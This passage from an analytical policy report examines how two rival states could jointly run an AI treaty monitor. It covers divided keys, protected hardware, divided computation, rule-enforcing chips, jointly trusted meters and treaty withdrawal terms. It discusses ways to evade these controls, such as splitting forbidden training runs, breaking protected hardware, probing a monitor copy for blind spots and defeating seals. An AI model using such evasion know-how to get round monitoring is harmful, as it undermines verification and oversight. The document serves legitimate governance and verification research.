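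Two valid signatures prove that both governments approved a package, but the package could still be harmful. The signatures also have no effect on a machine that doesn't check them, and someone with physical access can sometimes make a device accept software it should reject. B therefore has to trust hardware in A's building.

### Computing inside protected hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. A and B could combine their parts of the key there. The processor would hash the software loaded into the protected area and sign the hash with a secret key built in by its manufacturer. Each state would check the signature, confirm that the hash matched the approved package, and send its part of the key in a form that only the protected area could read. The protected area would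 then add 60 and 78, decrypt the weights and run the model without A's technicians seeing any of this.

This slows the processor little compared with more elaborate cryptography, because the processor works on readable data inside the protected area and does most of the extra encryption as data enters or leaves it. But B now has to trust whoever designed and made the processor. If that is a company in A, B will wonder whether A's intelligence services have copies of the built-in keys.

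B also has to trust that the area will withstand attack by its host. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's version for AI chips covered only a single server in April 2025, and Nvidia did not claim that it could resist sophisticated physical tampering. They thought such hardware might be good enough for regulation within one country, where a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to break it. They judged it probably insecure against a sophisticated attacker with unrestricted physical access, which would include a government with the machine in its own building.

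*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of AI models that companies offer over the internet. A customer could not adopt any of the hardware or cryptographic protections against the company running the model alone. If A ran the machines, B would be in the customer's position and would have to settle the protections before A built the data centre. Researchers had also tested defences on working commercial services less than half as often as attacks.

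### Running a model whose weights stay divided

A and B could avoid putting the weights together. Suppose the number 41 is now one of the model's weights, still divided into 60 and 78, and the model must multiply it by an input of 5. A's machine calculates 60 × 5 = 300, which becomes 9 after wrapping round at 97. B's machine calculates 78 × 5 = 390, which becomes 2. Neither machine ever holds the 41, but their results add up to 11, the same answer as multiplying 41 by 5 directly to get 205 and wrapping that round.

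A step is harder if the input is also secret or if the model must compare two numbers, because the machines then have to exchange disguised messages and use up random numbers prepared in advance. A language model takes a great many such steps for every word.

In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) measured one of the faster methods, which divides numbers between two servers as in the example. With one powerful graphics chip each, the servers took 1.1 seconds to process a text of 128 tokens using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and 5.1 seconds using GPT-Neo, a larger model. For that one text, the servers exchanged 3.9 gigabytes of data and consumed 66 gigabytes of single-use material.

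At that speed, one pair of machines could process about 17,000 records a day. The 100,000 monitored chips in the earlier example would produce 144 million readings a day, so processing them one at a time would take about 8,500 pairs. Distance would slow the work further. Ma and colleagues estimate that a third model, which took 3.0 seconds without network delays, would take 23 seconds over a connection with a delay of 4 milliseconds. A signal between Washington and Beijing takes more than 40 milliseconds.

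Larger models are much slower. Zhou and colleagues report about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights, using a method that divides the work among three parties. At that rate, a 500-token report would take about 42 hours. Adding neutral states to the computation would also slow it. *Federated Inference* (2026) found that going from two parties to five raised the time for small neural networks from under a second to several seconds, excluding network delay.

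These methods suit rivals better than ordinary companies in one respect. The design tested by Ma and colleagues is secure only if the two servers do not pool their information, and A and B are unlikely to share theirs. But the design also requires both servers to follow the rules, which rivals can't assume. Other researchers have designed methods for cases where servers cheat, and Ma and colleagues call extending their own approach to such cases an important next step.

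Their timings are also for a model with public weights and a secret input. Hiding the weights as well would add work. And someone has to prepare the random numbers without learning the secrets they protect.

With this method, neither state has to trust the other's machine with the weights. That may justify its slowness for small calculations. For example, if A and B each had a secret total of chip activity, they could find out whether the sum exceeded a limit without revealing either total. The method is far too slow in 2026 to run a large treaty monitor.

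### Chips that carry the treaty's rules

Besides using the divided key and signatures to control the shared system, the two states could build treaty rules into the chips that the system monitors. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) introduce this idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first of three reports for ARIA, a British government research funding agency. Each AI chip would have a small second processor that checks the chip's activity against a set of rules. A protective enclosure around both would either show signs of tampering or disable the chip when someone interferes.

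One possible rule limits the computing used in a training run, as A and B's treaty does. A simple running total would not work, because chips in a large run constantly pass results back and forth, and the same operations would be counted more than once. In Petrie and Aarne's example, a chip does 2,000 operations and sends its result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends the result back. If the first chip adds the incoming total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it records 5,000 operations instead of the true 3,000.

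In their solution, each second processor keeps a separate count for every chip whose work might have affected its data. It sends the whole list of counts with any data that leaves the chip, and for each entry the receiver keeps the higher of its own count and the one it received. Even with a million chips, the list would take only about 30 megabytes.

A state could try to split a forbidden run into several permitted ones by feeding the result of each into the next. To slow this down, the second processor could delay unexplained outside data. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a delay of three months, a state would need more than two years to reach 10^27 this way. It could still cheat by using older chips that lack the second processor, so the treaty would have to count those chips too.

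The third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), examines who could change the chips' rules. In the basic version of its design, the chips accept new rules only if every state in a small group has signed them. Each set of rules expires after a period such as three months, and a chip without a valid set locks. Expiry keeps a state from ignoring an unwelcome update, but it would also let any one state shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next set.

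To prevent that, the report would let some fraction of the group extend the existing rules. With only two states, that means either one state or both. If one signature is enough, A could agree to stricter rules with B and then secretly extend the old ones on some of its own chips. If both must sign, B can threaten to lock A's chips until A makes a concession.

This is a much greater power than the right to stop a treaty monitor, because it could shut down A's AI industry. The report notes that some people might welcome such a mutual veto, since it would let a state that is falling behind slow the leader. A government in the lead would probably see it as a reason not to sign. The chips could instead fall back on basic rules that permit small computations, though the report describes these as very difficult to build into early versions.

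Enforced rules carry another danger if one state finds a way round them. If A secretly frees its own chips, it can keep B's bound by refusing to sign any change. With chips that only report what they do, B could abandon the limits as soon as it detected cheating.

The report offers a simple model of this choice. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1 to each state, winning an AI race be worth W, and losing it be worth nothing. Let c be the chance that a race ends in a catastrophe, also worth nothing, and p the chance that the first state to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Cheating is attractive only if

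W × (1 − c) × p > 1

If W is 1.5 and c is 10%, cheating is attractive only when p is above 74%. Chips that only report should keep p closer to 50%, because the other state can respond quickly, while a secret way around enforced rules could push it much higher. The threshold depends heavily on how much governments value winning. If W is 2, a p of 56% is enough to make cheating attractive.

These arguments concern hardware that no country had deployed at scale when the reports appeared in 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype based on power measurements. They thought chips with built-in changes might take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer started work to displace older hardware in frontier AI development. Adding components to existing chips might take two to four years if it proved straightforward. In *Proving the Negative* (August 2026), Daley still called it conjecture that monitoring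 could separate evidence of compliance from other secrets when the opponent was a state.

| Method | What goes in | What the machinery checks | Cost in speed | Maturity in 2026 | Hardware that must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided key | Each state's part | That enough parts are present | Negligible | Mature | The machine that puts the key together |
| Two-signature updates | A package and two signatures | That both states signed that exact package | Negligible | Mature for a single signer, easy to extend to two | The device that checks the signatures |
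| Protected hardware | Encrypted weights and records | That the approved software is loaded | Mainly extra encryption | On sale, but doubtful against a host government | The processor, including its maker's built-in keys |
| Divided computation | Divided weights or records | In the basic version, nothing, since it assumes both follow the rules | Seconds per short text for small models, minutes per token for larger ones | Research | Each state's own machine and the source of random numbers |
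| Governed chips | Chip activity and signed rules | That a computation fits the rules | Unmeasured | Designs and an early prototype in 2025 | The second processor and its enclosure |

### Where to put the machines

If the shared system runs in A, B can withhold its signature from updates and its part of the key from new sessions. But A can cut the power at any moment and has years to try to break the system's protections. If it succeeds even once, it has the weights permanently. Hosting the system in B reverses these positions. Either location might be tolerable if the other state hosted something of equal value, but a government that had already extracted the weights would have less to lose from a dispute.

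Hosting the machines in a third country would put them out of both states' reach, making a quiet theft harder and a seizure much more serious. It would also give the host some of the power that the treaty was meant to divide between A and B. The host could switch the system off, and either state might press it to do so. Its technicians would become targets for both intelligence services. The move would not settle who controls the sensors, which have to stay in the data centres of A and B, and either state could still cut the cable that carries its readings abroad.

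With a complete copy in each country, A and B could run the same approved version on the same records and compare the reports. A could not falsify the reports B got from its own copy, and a power failure in one country would not end the monitoring in both. If the reports differed by more than the small differences normal between machines, the engineers would know there was a fault in the records, the software or one of the machines.

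Duplication weakens the right to stop, because A could turn off its own copy and withhold its records but could not make B turn off the other. It also lets each government study its copy for as long as it likes. A could test its copy with thousands of invented records until it found a pattern of chip use that the monitor missed. B's copy would also need A's records, so A would have to let B read them or trust protected hardware in B's building to keep them secret.

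For a treaty monitor, two copies seem the best of the four choices, provided the records contain only information each state can safely show the other, such as electricity use and chip counts. The monitor's main job is to produce reports that both governments believe, and each is more likely to believe reports from a machine it holds itself. For a system whose weights would be dangerous for one government to hold, two copies would be the worst choice, and keeping the system in a neutral country with strong physical protection would be better.

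### Equipment that host and inspector must both trust

Wherever the AI model runs, its readings will come from instruments that one state hosts and the other relies on. Arms inspectors had this problem long before AI. If B supplies a power meter for a data centre in A, A may suspect that the meter also collects data from the machines and secretly sends it to B. If A supplies the meter, B may suspect that it reads low. Testing the meter doesn't resolve either suspicion, because whoever had it last could have altered it.

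In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, described part of the remedy, which had taken nearly two decades to develop. Simmons assumed that the host and the inspector would both cheat if they could. His scheme joins two or more authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed.

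A simplified version for A and B would put two sealed modules beside the meter, one from each state. If the meter reads 40 megawatts, each module uses its own secret key to calculate a short code from the reading and the time. The reading leaves the building unencrypted, so A can see exactly what B receives. If A changes the 40 to 30, B's code no longer matches. B can't back up an invented reading of 90 to accuse A, because it can't produce A's code for that reading. The codes also depend on the time, so neither state can pass off an old reading as a new one.

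In Simmons's full scheme, no group of parties can forge data undetected unless it includes all of them, and an outside arbiter can also verify that the data are authentic. This would help A and B if a third party had to settle an accusation of cheating. But Simmons deliberately did not address deception that happens before the data exist. If A connects the meter to a cable that carries only half the electricity, both modules will still authenticate the misleading number.

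The two states therefore also need to trust the instrument and its installation, and one way to start is to design it together. Each side's engineers can examine the plans, remove parts that serve no agreed purpose and try to defeat the finished instrument. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He argues that AI needs the same kind of joint testing before governments settle into negotiating positions, but in much shorter cycles.

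Even if a design is sound, a particular unit may not follow it. Random selection helps detect such units. Suppose A builds 20 supposedly identical meters. B chooses 10 at random to take home and dismantle, then chooses one of the other 10 to install. If A has rigged one meter, there is a 50% chance that B dismantles it and only a 5% chance that B installs it. Rigging two raises the chance of discovery to 76% and slightly lowers the chance that a rigged meter ends up in use undetected. The dismantled meters can't go back into service, because A would no longer trust them.

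Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar check for governed chips, in which experts publish the design and compare it with scans of randomly selected chips. This can catch a chip that departs from the design, but not a weakness hidden in the design itself. The calculation for the meters also assumes that B will recognise a rigged meter when it takes one apart. That is much easier with a simple meter than with a modern processor, which is a good reason to keep jointly trusted equipment simple.

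Petrie and Aarne also consider fitting equipment with processors from different manufacturers and comparing their outputs. A and B could each supply one processor, and the equipment would accept a result only if the two outputs matched. Neither state could then falsify a result alone, although either could interrupt the work by making its own processor produce a different output.

Seals show whether anyone has opened equipment after its installation. Petrie and Aarne note that people apparently defeated some Cold War seals, but they think an attacker would struggle to do this to a large share of a data centre's chips without being noticed. That makes seals fairly useful for the chips under observation, since A would have to tamper with thousands of them to hide a large training run. Seals protect the monitor less well, because opening a single machine might be enough. The monitor's machines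 need cameras, frequent inspections by both states and enclosures that erase their keys when someone breaks in. The strongest commercial enclosures of this kind protect small cryptographic devices. Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of the current models, but could not say how well they would resist a government.

Requiring more inspection can also make the host state less willing to agree. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley recalls that inspections offered reassurance but also opportunities for espionage. The two sides did not agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections most. Data from AI chips could cause a similar dispute, because even a basic record of chip activity may reveal how often a laboratory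 runs experiments or how reliable its machines are. Daley therefore wants the inspected state to be able to check what the monitoring equipment collected, kept and passed on.

A and B could sometimes do without a jointly trusted electronic device. An optical splitter is a passive component that divides the light in a fibre-optic cable into two beams. If each state directed one beam to a computer it had built itself, both would receive the same data, and neither would have to trust the other's processor to copy it. B would still need inspectors to make sure that no other cable left the building.

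## Withdrawing from the shared system

Inspectors, meters and seals are useful only while the host government lets them stay. State A can cut the cables from its data centres and send State B's inspectors home, and no digital signature will stop it. But the treaty can specify how much warning B gets, what A may take and what B keeps.

### Four acts called withdrawal

"Withdrawal" can mean four things. A state may stop taking part, which means it no longer supplies records, staff or money and gives up its votes. It may remove its data and hardware. It may keep a copy of the model or the records. Or it may end the system for both states. A temporary stop is not withdrawal, because the state keeps its rights and duties while the model is off.

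| Act | Who should decide | What B has left |
|---|---|---|
| Ceasing to take part | A alone, after a notice period | A monitor that sees only B's own data centres |
| Removing data and hardware | A alone for its machines and sensors, both states for archived records | The evidence of what A did before it left |
| Keeping a copy | Both states | If both refuse, a promise from A that B cannot fully check |
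| Ending the system for both | Both states | Nothing, but only if B agreed |

Either state should be free to stop taking part, because a state forced to stay could still undermine the system by handing over records late and delaying inspectors' visas. But a departing state should not be able to remove records from the archive on its own, because it could take away proof that it had broken the treaty. The two states could agree to delete raw records that reveal secrets and keep the signed reports.

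Copies are the hardest to control. If each country already hosts a complete copy of the monitor, A can keep its copy when it leaves, whatever the treaty says. This may do limited harm, since the monitor no longer watches A's data centres, though A could study its copy to prepare for a later return. If the system were more powerful, keeping a copy might be A's main reason for leaving. No inspection can prove that a government has deleted every copy of a file, so a ban on keeping copies works only if the machines prevented A from making one.

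A can also end the system for both states while claiming only to leave it, for example by destroying its part of a divided key or, if it hosts most of the machines, by destroying its own chips. A neutral third party that A trusts could hold a sealed copy of A's part of the key and release it to B when A's notice period ends.

The treaty must also settle what happens to the limit on training when a state leaves the monitor. A might leave and insist that it still respected the limit. B would then have to observe the limit without any assurance that A was doing the same. Leaving the monitor should therefore also count as notice of withdrawal from the limit, so that both states are free of it on the same day.

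### When staying is worth more than leaving

Suppose the system is worth b to A in each year that A takes part. If A leaves, it gets a one-time gain of g that year and x in every later year. Let d be the weight A gives to next year relative to this one. Staying for good is worth b + db + d²b and so on, which adds up to b/(1 − d). A therefore stays if

b/(1 − d) ≥ g + d·x/(1 − d)

With b = 10, x = 6 and d = 0.9, staying is worth 100 and leaving is worth g + 54, so A stays as long as g is at most 46.

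The weight d is lower for an impatient government, and also for one that expects to lose office or expects the system to be obsolete soon. If d falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the highest g at which A stays drops from 46 to 26. A change in x, the value outside, matters more than an equal change in g because x recurs every year. With d = 0.9, lowering x by 1 does as much to keep A in the system as lowering g by 9.

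A year's notice makes leaving less attractive to A because B can use the year to prepare. The delay alone has no such effect. If A goes on receiving its usual 10 during the notice period, both sides of the comparison move back by a year and the limit on g remains 46. Suppose g is 60, of which 30 comes from surprising B, 20 from keeping a copy and 10 from a last look at B's raw records. A leaves because g is above the limit. If a year's notice removes 20 of the gain from surprise, g falls to 40 and A stays. Closing A's access to B's raw records on the day it gives notice lowers g to 30, and an effective ban on copies lowers it to 10. A can weaken all three measures by preparing in secret and copying what it wants before it announces anything.

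Rapid progress in AI may raise g, because even a short lead could be worth a great deal. If g starts at 10 and grows by 50% a year, it reaches about 51 after four years, and a state that was content to stay would then leave. Progress could also lower g by making an old copy of the model worthless, but B can't count on that.

A state is more likely to leave if it fears that the other will. Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance each year that B will leave before the next, and that A would then also get 6 a year. The highest g at which A stays falls from 46 to about 27. If A is certain that B will leave next year, the limit falls to 10. Each state may therefore leave before it has much to gain, to avoid being the second to leave.

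### An agreement that one state comes to regret

The benefit b can also change when the system does what both states asked. A monitor with limited computing and few inspectors must choose which sites to examine first, and A and B will want different choices. Even if the monitor ignores their combined benefit when deciding whom to obey, it needs some way to weigh their interests in its ordinary work.

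*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) examines how an AI should act for two parties with different goals and beliefs. It looks for Pareto optimal policies, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, each judging by its own beliefs. If the parties share beliefs, the AI can give each one's interests a fixed weight, as the economist John Harsanyi had shown earlier. If their beliefs differ, the AI must multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party gave to what the AI has since observed.

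Suppose A puts the chance that a third country will start a forbidden training run this year at 80%, and B puts it at 20%. Both states start with a weight of 0.5. If the run happens, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which are 0.8 and 0.2 as shares of the total. If a second event then happens that A and B had also put at 80% and 20%, A's share rises to about 0.94. If the first run doesn't happen, B's share becomes 0.8 and A's becomes 0.2.

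Critch explains giving more weight to a good forecaster's interests as a bet, using the example of Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's sensors will show a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure they will show a green one. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it appears red and to Bob when it appears green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the bet, and no robot that gives their interests fixed weights can offer both of them an expected value of 27.

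But once the cake appears red, Bob gets nothing and wishes he had asked for half. Critch and Russell (2017) acknowledge this difficulty in *Servant of Many Masters*. They hope such agreements will make rivals more willing to share an AI than to race, but only if the parties still uphold the contract "after its implicit bets have been settled". They also expect that whenever parties with different beliefs bargain for the best terms available, their contracts will contain such bets, even if no one calls them bets.

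In a small simulation, the losing side would notice only when the AI turned away from that side's goal. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, put an AI on a grid with two goals, one for each of two principals. One principal believed that every move would succeed, and the other that each move had a 20% chance of failing. In a world where every move succeeded, the AI first headed for the second principal's goal. After eight successes in a row, to which the second principal would have assigned a probability of about 17%, it turned towards the first principal's goal. The second principal's expected reward, estimated from 100 simulated runs at each point, fell sharply only at the turn.

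Desai and colleagues remark that losing parties may be tempted to end the cooperation, though the principals in their simulation had no way to leave. In one simulated world, moves could fail, but the first principal considered failure impossible. When the first move failed, the weight given to that principal's interests immediately fell to zero.

B would have a reason to leave. If its smaller weight lowers its benefit from 10 to 7 a year, the highest gain from leaving (g) at which it stays falls from 46 to 16. At a benefit of 5, it would leave even at a loss of up to 4. B might prefer to demand an update that restores its old weight. A has no reason to agree, so B would have to threaten to leave, or to veto an update that A needed.

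A and B could set a minimum for the loser's benefit. With g = 20, x = 6 and d = 0.9, B stays as long as it gets at least 7.4 a year, so the treaty could let its benefit fall from 10 to as low as 7.4. Both states would expect to gain less from the bet, but the loser would still want to keep the arrangement. They should also avoid betting on any event that either state can bring about, because that state could then win by arranging the outcome.

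Critch notes that his theorem leaves out each party's best alternative to an agreement. A policy that serves A alone is also Pareto optimal, but B would never agree to it. The theorem also assumes that each party knows what the other believes. Governments keep much of their intelligence secret, so A may have bet against B without knowing what evidence B already had.

### How existing agreements let states leave

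Most arms control treaties let a state leave on its own judgment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests (Tehran Times, *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*). It must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council (Zee News, *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*).

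| Agreement | Terms for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | Three months' notice, with reasons | North Korea announced its exit in 1993 and again in 2003 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Six months' notice, with reasons | The United States left in August 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Three months' notice, with reasons | Russia suspended participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 |
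| Space station agreement, 1998 | One year's notice, no reasons needed | Russia announced in 2022 that it would leave, then stayed |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | UN sanctions return 30 days after a complaint unless the Security Council votes otherwise | The sanctions returned in September 2025 |

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. When it revived its withdrawal on 10 January 2003, it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. A and B should provide that a state which cancels its notice must serve the full notice period if it later decides to withdraw. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions even though the country had declared itself outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that these consequences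 did not stop its nuclear programme.

Iran's case shows how an exit clause can affect bargaining before a state uses it. Lawmakers introduced a bill to leave the treaty in March 2026, after American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites. Ebrahim Rezaei, a spokesman for the parliament's security committee, complained that the treaty had "brought us no benefit". In the formula's terms, he was claiming that b had fallen to zero. Leaving would free Iran from the treaty's limits and from routine international inspections, according to Business Today's *Iran moves to fast track exit from Nuclear Non Proliferation Treaty*. In October, Iran's foreign ministry said that the country would meet its obligations as long as it remained a member. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reported that in late November parliament was ready to pass an exit law once the leadership decided. For those eight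 months, other governments had to bargain with Iran knowing that it might leave at three months' notice.

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. On 2 February 2019, the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Both countries suspended their obligations during the notice period, so the notice period did not restrain either of them for long. On 18 August, 16 days after the withdrawal took effect, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. A notice period protects the remaining state only if the withdrawing state's obligations continue until the last day and the remaining state can still check that they are being met.

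Russia avoided even the three months' notice that New START required for withdrawal by suspending its participation instead. President Putin announced the suspension on 21 February 2023. The treaty did not provide for suspension, and Washington called it legally invalid. Russia said it would keep to the limits on warheads, but there were no more inspections or data exchanges to confirm this. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 because its text allowed only one extension of up to five years. Expiry is the easiest exit because neither side has to accuse the other or explain itself. If A and B choose a fixed term, each can leave on the final day by refusing to renew.

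The space station agreement is closer to what A and B need, because it concerns a machine that has to keep running. The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European states signed it in 1998. A partner may leave after one year's notice, and during that year all the partners must try to agree on the terms of its departure so that the station can continue. Canada, which supplied the robotic arm, accepted a special duty. If it leaves, it must make sure the United States can keep using the Canadian equipment, and hand over drawings, software and spare parts. The United States would compensate Canada for any equipment it took over.

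The station's design also gives its partners a reason to stay. The Russian section has relied on American solar panels for much of its power, and the station has relied mainly on Russian engines to hold its orbit. In July 2022, five months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the head of its space agency announced that Russia would leave after 2024. The following year, Russia agreed to stay until 2028. Neither section was much use to its owner alone, so x in the formula was low, and nobody had to threaten a penalty.

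A and B could adopt the same duty to keep the system running. If A leaves, it might have to hand over documentation and maintenance tools for the machines in B. But A could hardly be expected to leave its sensors in place the way Canada would leave its robotic arm, so the monitor would still be unable to observe A's data centres.

### Snapback: when doing nothing ends the benefit

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Its negotiators feared that Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back. They therefore agreed that if a participant complained that Iran had seriously failed to keep the deal, the old sanctions would return unless the Security Council passed a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Britain or France could bring back the sanctions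 against the wishes of everyone else.

Britain, France and Germany lodged their complaint against Iran on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the mechanism was due to expire. On 19 September only four of the UN Security Council's 15 members voted to continue the sanctions relief. The proposal needed nine votes, so it failed without a veto, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, New York time. They were again part of the Council's rules, but Russia and China rejected the move as invalid, and the mechanism could not make those two governments enforce the sanctions.

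In August 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, the United States tried to use the deal's process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran. It argued that it still had the right to do so because the Security Council's resolution listed it as a participant, but most of the Council disagreed. A treaty between two rival states that share an AI system should therefore list the powers that a state loses by leaving, and when it loses each one.

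A and B could agree to a snapback rule to deal with a state that breaks its duties but refuses to leave. If B complained of a serious breach, A would lose access to the shared records and any trade benefits under the treaty after 30 days unless both governments voted to continue it, so A could not block the loss with a veto. But B could also end A's access by complaining without good cause. With only two states in the treaty, this would come close to ending the system for both. B would have less reason to do this if its own benefits lapsed on the same day.

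### Twelve months' notice and no chips

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) begins its withdrawal article with the usual terms. The agreement has no end date, and a state may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, while the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days.

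The draft goes further than any withdrawal clause its drafters could readily find. During the 12 months, the leaving state must help inspectors confirm that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must give up or permanently disable every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, along with its advanced chip-making equipment. If it later tries to build superintelligence, other states may respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military attack.

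In the formula, these terms mainly affect x. If losing its chips lowered A's value outside from 6 to 1, A would stay until g exceeded 91. But A might not give up the chips. A state that believes its supreme interests are in danger is unlikely to disarm before leaving, and a government that expected to leave one day could start hiding chips years before it gave notice.

The draft is hardest to enforce against the United States and China, the two states it depends on most. Their executive council acts only by unanimous consensus, as MIRI's *Summary* confirms. A leaving state must either disable its chips or move them to a place the council approves. If China gave notice, it would remain on the council for 12 months and could block any decision against itself. The United States could still act alone, because the draft allows a member to take military action on credible evidence and has the council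 review it afterwards. Enforcing the rule on giving up chips would therefore depend on the threat of war between nuclear powers.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It for many countries, avoids that deadlock. A council of 15 makes most decisions by majority, so a leaving state could not block them alone. The draft also starts to limit the damage before anyone leaves. When one member wants to send chip-making equipment to another, officials must consider the risk that the receiving state will withdraw. A and B could apply the same test to anything the shared system would let a partner accumulate.

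Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers to withdrawal that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chip clusters, or keep important hardware in third countries that could seize it. Such measures would strongly discourage either state from leaving, but they would also let either state extract concessions in other disputes, as would chips that lock without both states' signatures.

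### Free exit or costly exit

States are unlikely to join a system they can't leave, and they have good reason to refuse. Suppose state A thinks there is a 70% chance that the system will be worth 10 a year to it and a 30% chance that it will do it 5 a year of harm. Staying out is worth 6 a year, or 60 over ten years. If A could never leave, joining would be worth an average of 5.5 a year, or 55, so A would refuse. If A can leave after a year, once it knows which kind of system it has joined, joining is worth about 85, so the right to leave makes A more willing to join.

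But the agreement can include a penalty for leaving. With a penalty of 50, joining is still worth about 71 to A, and A will still leave a system that harms it. The penalty also gives A much more reason to stay in a system that works, because it reduces g by 50. A more suspicious government might not accept it. If A puts the chance of harm at 60%, joining is worth about 69 without the penalty but only 42 with it. A penalty is therefore hardest to agree on for the states that most need reassurance about each other.

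Defenders of costly exit worry that a state will threaten to leave in order to win concessions. Suppose g is 50, so that leaving is worth 104 to A and staying is worth 100. An extra 0.4 a year would be enough to keep A in. But if A's exit would reduce B's value from 10 a year to 2, B would concede up to 8 a year to prevent it, and A could demand nearly all of that. The threat may work even if A doesn't intend to leave, because B can't observe g or x. Critch notes that a party has an incentive to exaggerate how well it would do without an agreement, to get a higher priority in the AI's decisions. With an exit cost of 10, A would do worse by leaving than by staying, and B could ignore the threat if it knew that g was no more than 50.

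When both states are free to leave, their threats to do so will tend to cancel out only if both would lose about as much by leaving. The state with more chips, or with a better monitor of its own, would lose less and so will get its way more often. Making the states equally dependent on the system would help, but governments can't easily arrange that by treaty.

A penalty for leaving can also fall on the wrong state. If B cheats and A leaves in response, A is penalized for B's breach. B might even cheat in the hope that A would stay to avoid the penalty. The penalty should therefore not apply to a state that leaves because the other has broken the treaty. But A should not be the one to decide whether B broke it, because A could then claim a breach whenever it wanted to leave. Instead, the two states could each deposit a large sum with a neutral institution. If A left, arbitrators chosen in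 advance would either award its deposit to B or return it. Such a ruling would be easier to enforce than an order to stay in the system, because the institution would already hold the money. However, no deposit is likely to be large enough to deter a government that expects to win an AI race by leaving.

The most promising arrangement is probably to let each state leave on its own, but only after a long notice period. If A decided to leave, it would give 12 months' notice. It would lose access to B's raw records immediately, but the meters and the limit on training would stay in force until the last day. A long notice period is easier to accept here than in a treaty with no right to stop anything, because a government that believed the system was harming it could still stop the AI model the same day.

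The right length for the notice period depends on the training limit. Under a limit of 10^24 operations, a state with 100,000 H100 chips could finish a forbidden run within hours of leaving, so B would get almost no warning beyond the notice period. Under a limit of 10^27, the same state would need months, so B could accept a shorter notice period.

If A leaves, it may later want to return, perhaps after a change of government. B should welcome this, but A may have trained forbidden models in the meantime or used its copy of the monitor to learn how to deceive it. Before A's votes and access resume, the two states would have to recount A's chips, account for what those chips did while unmonitored, and probably replace the monitor with a version that A has never had sole control of.
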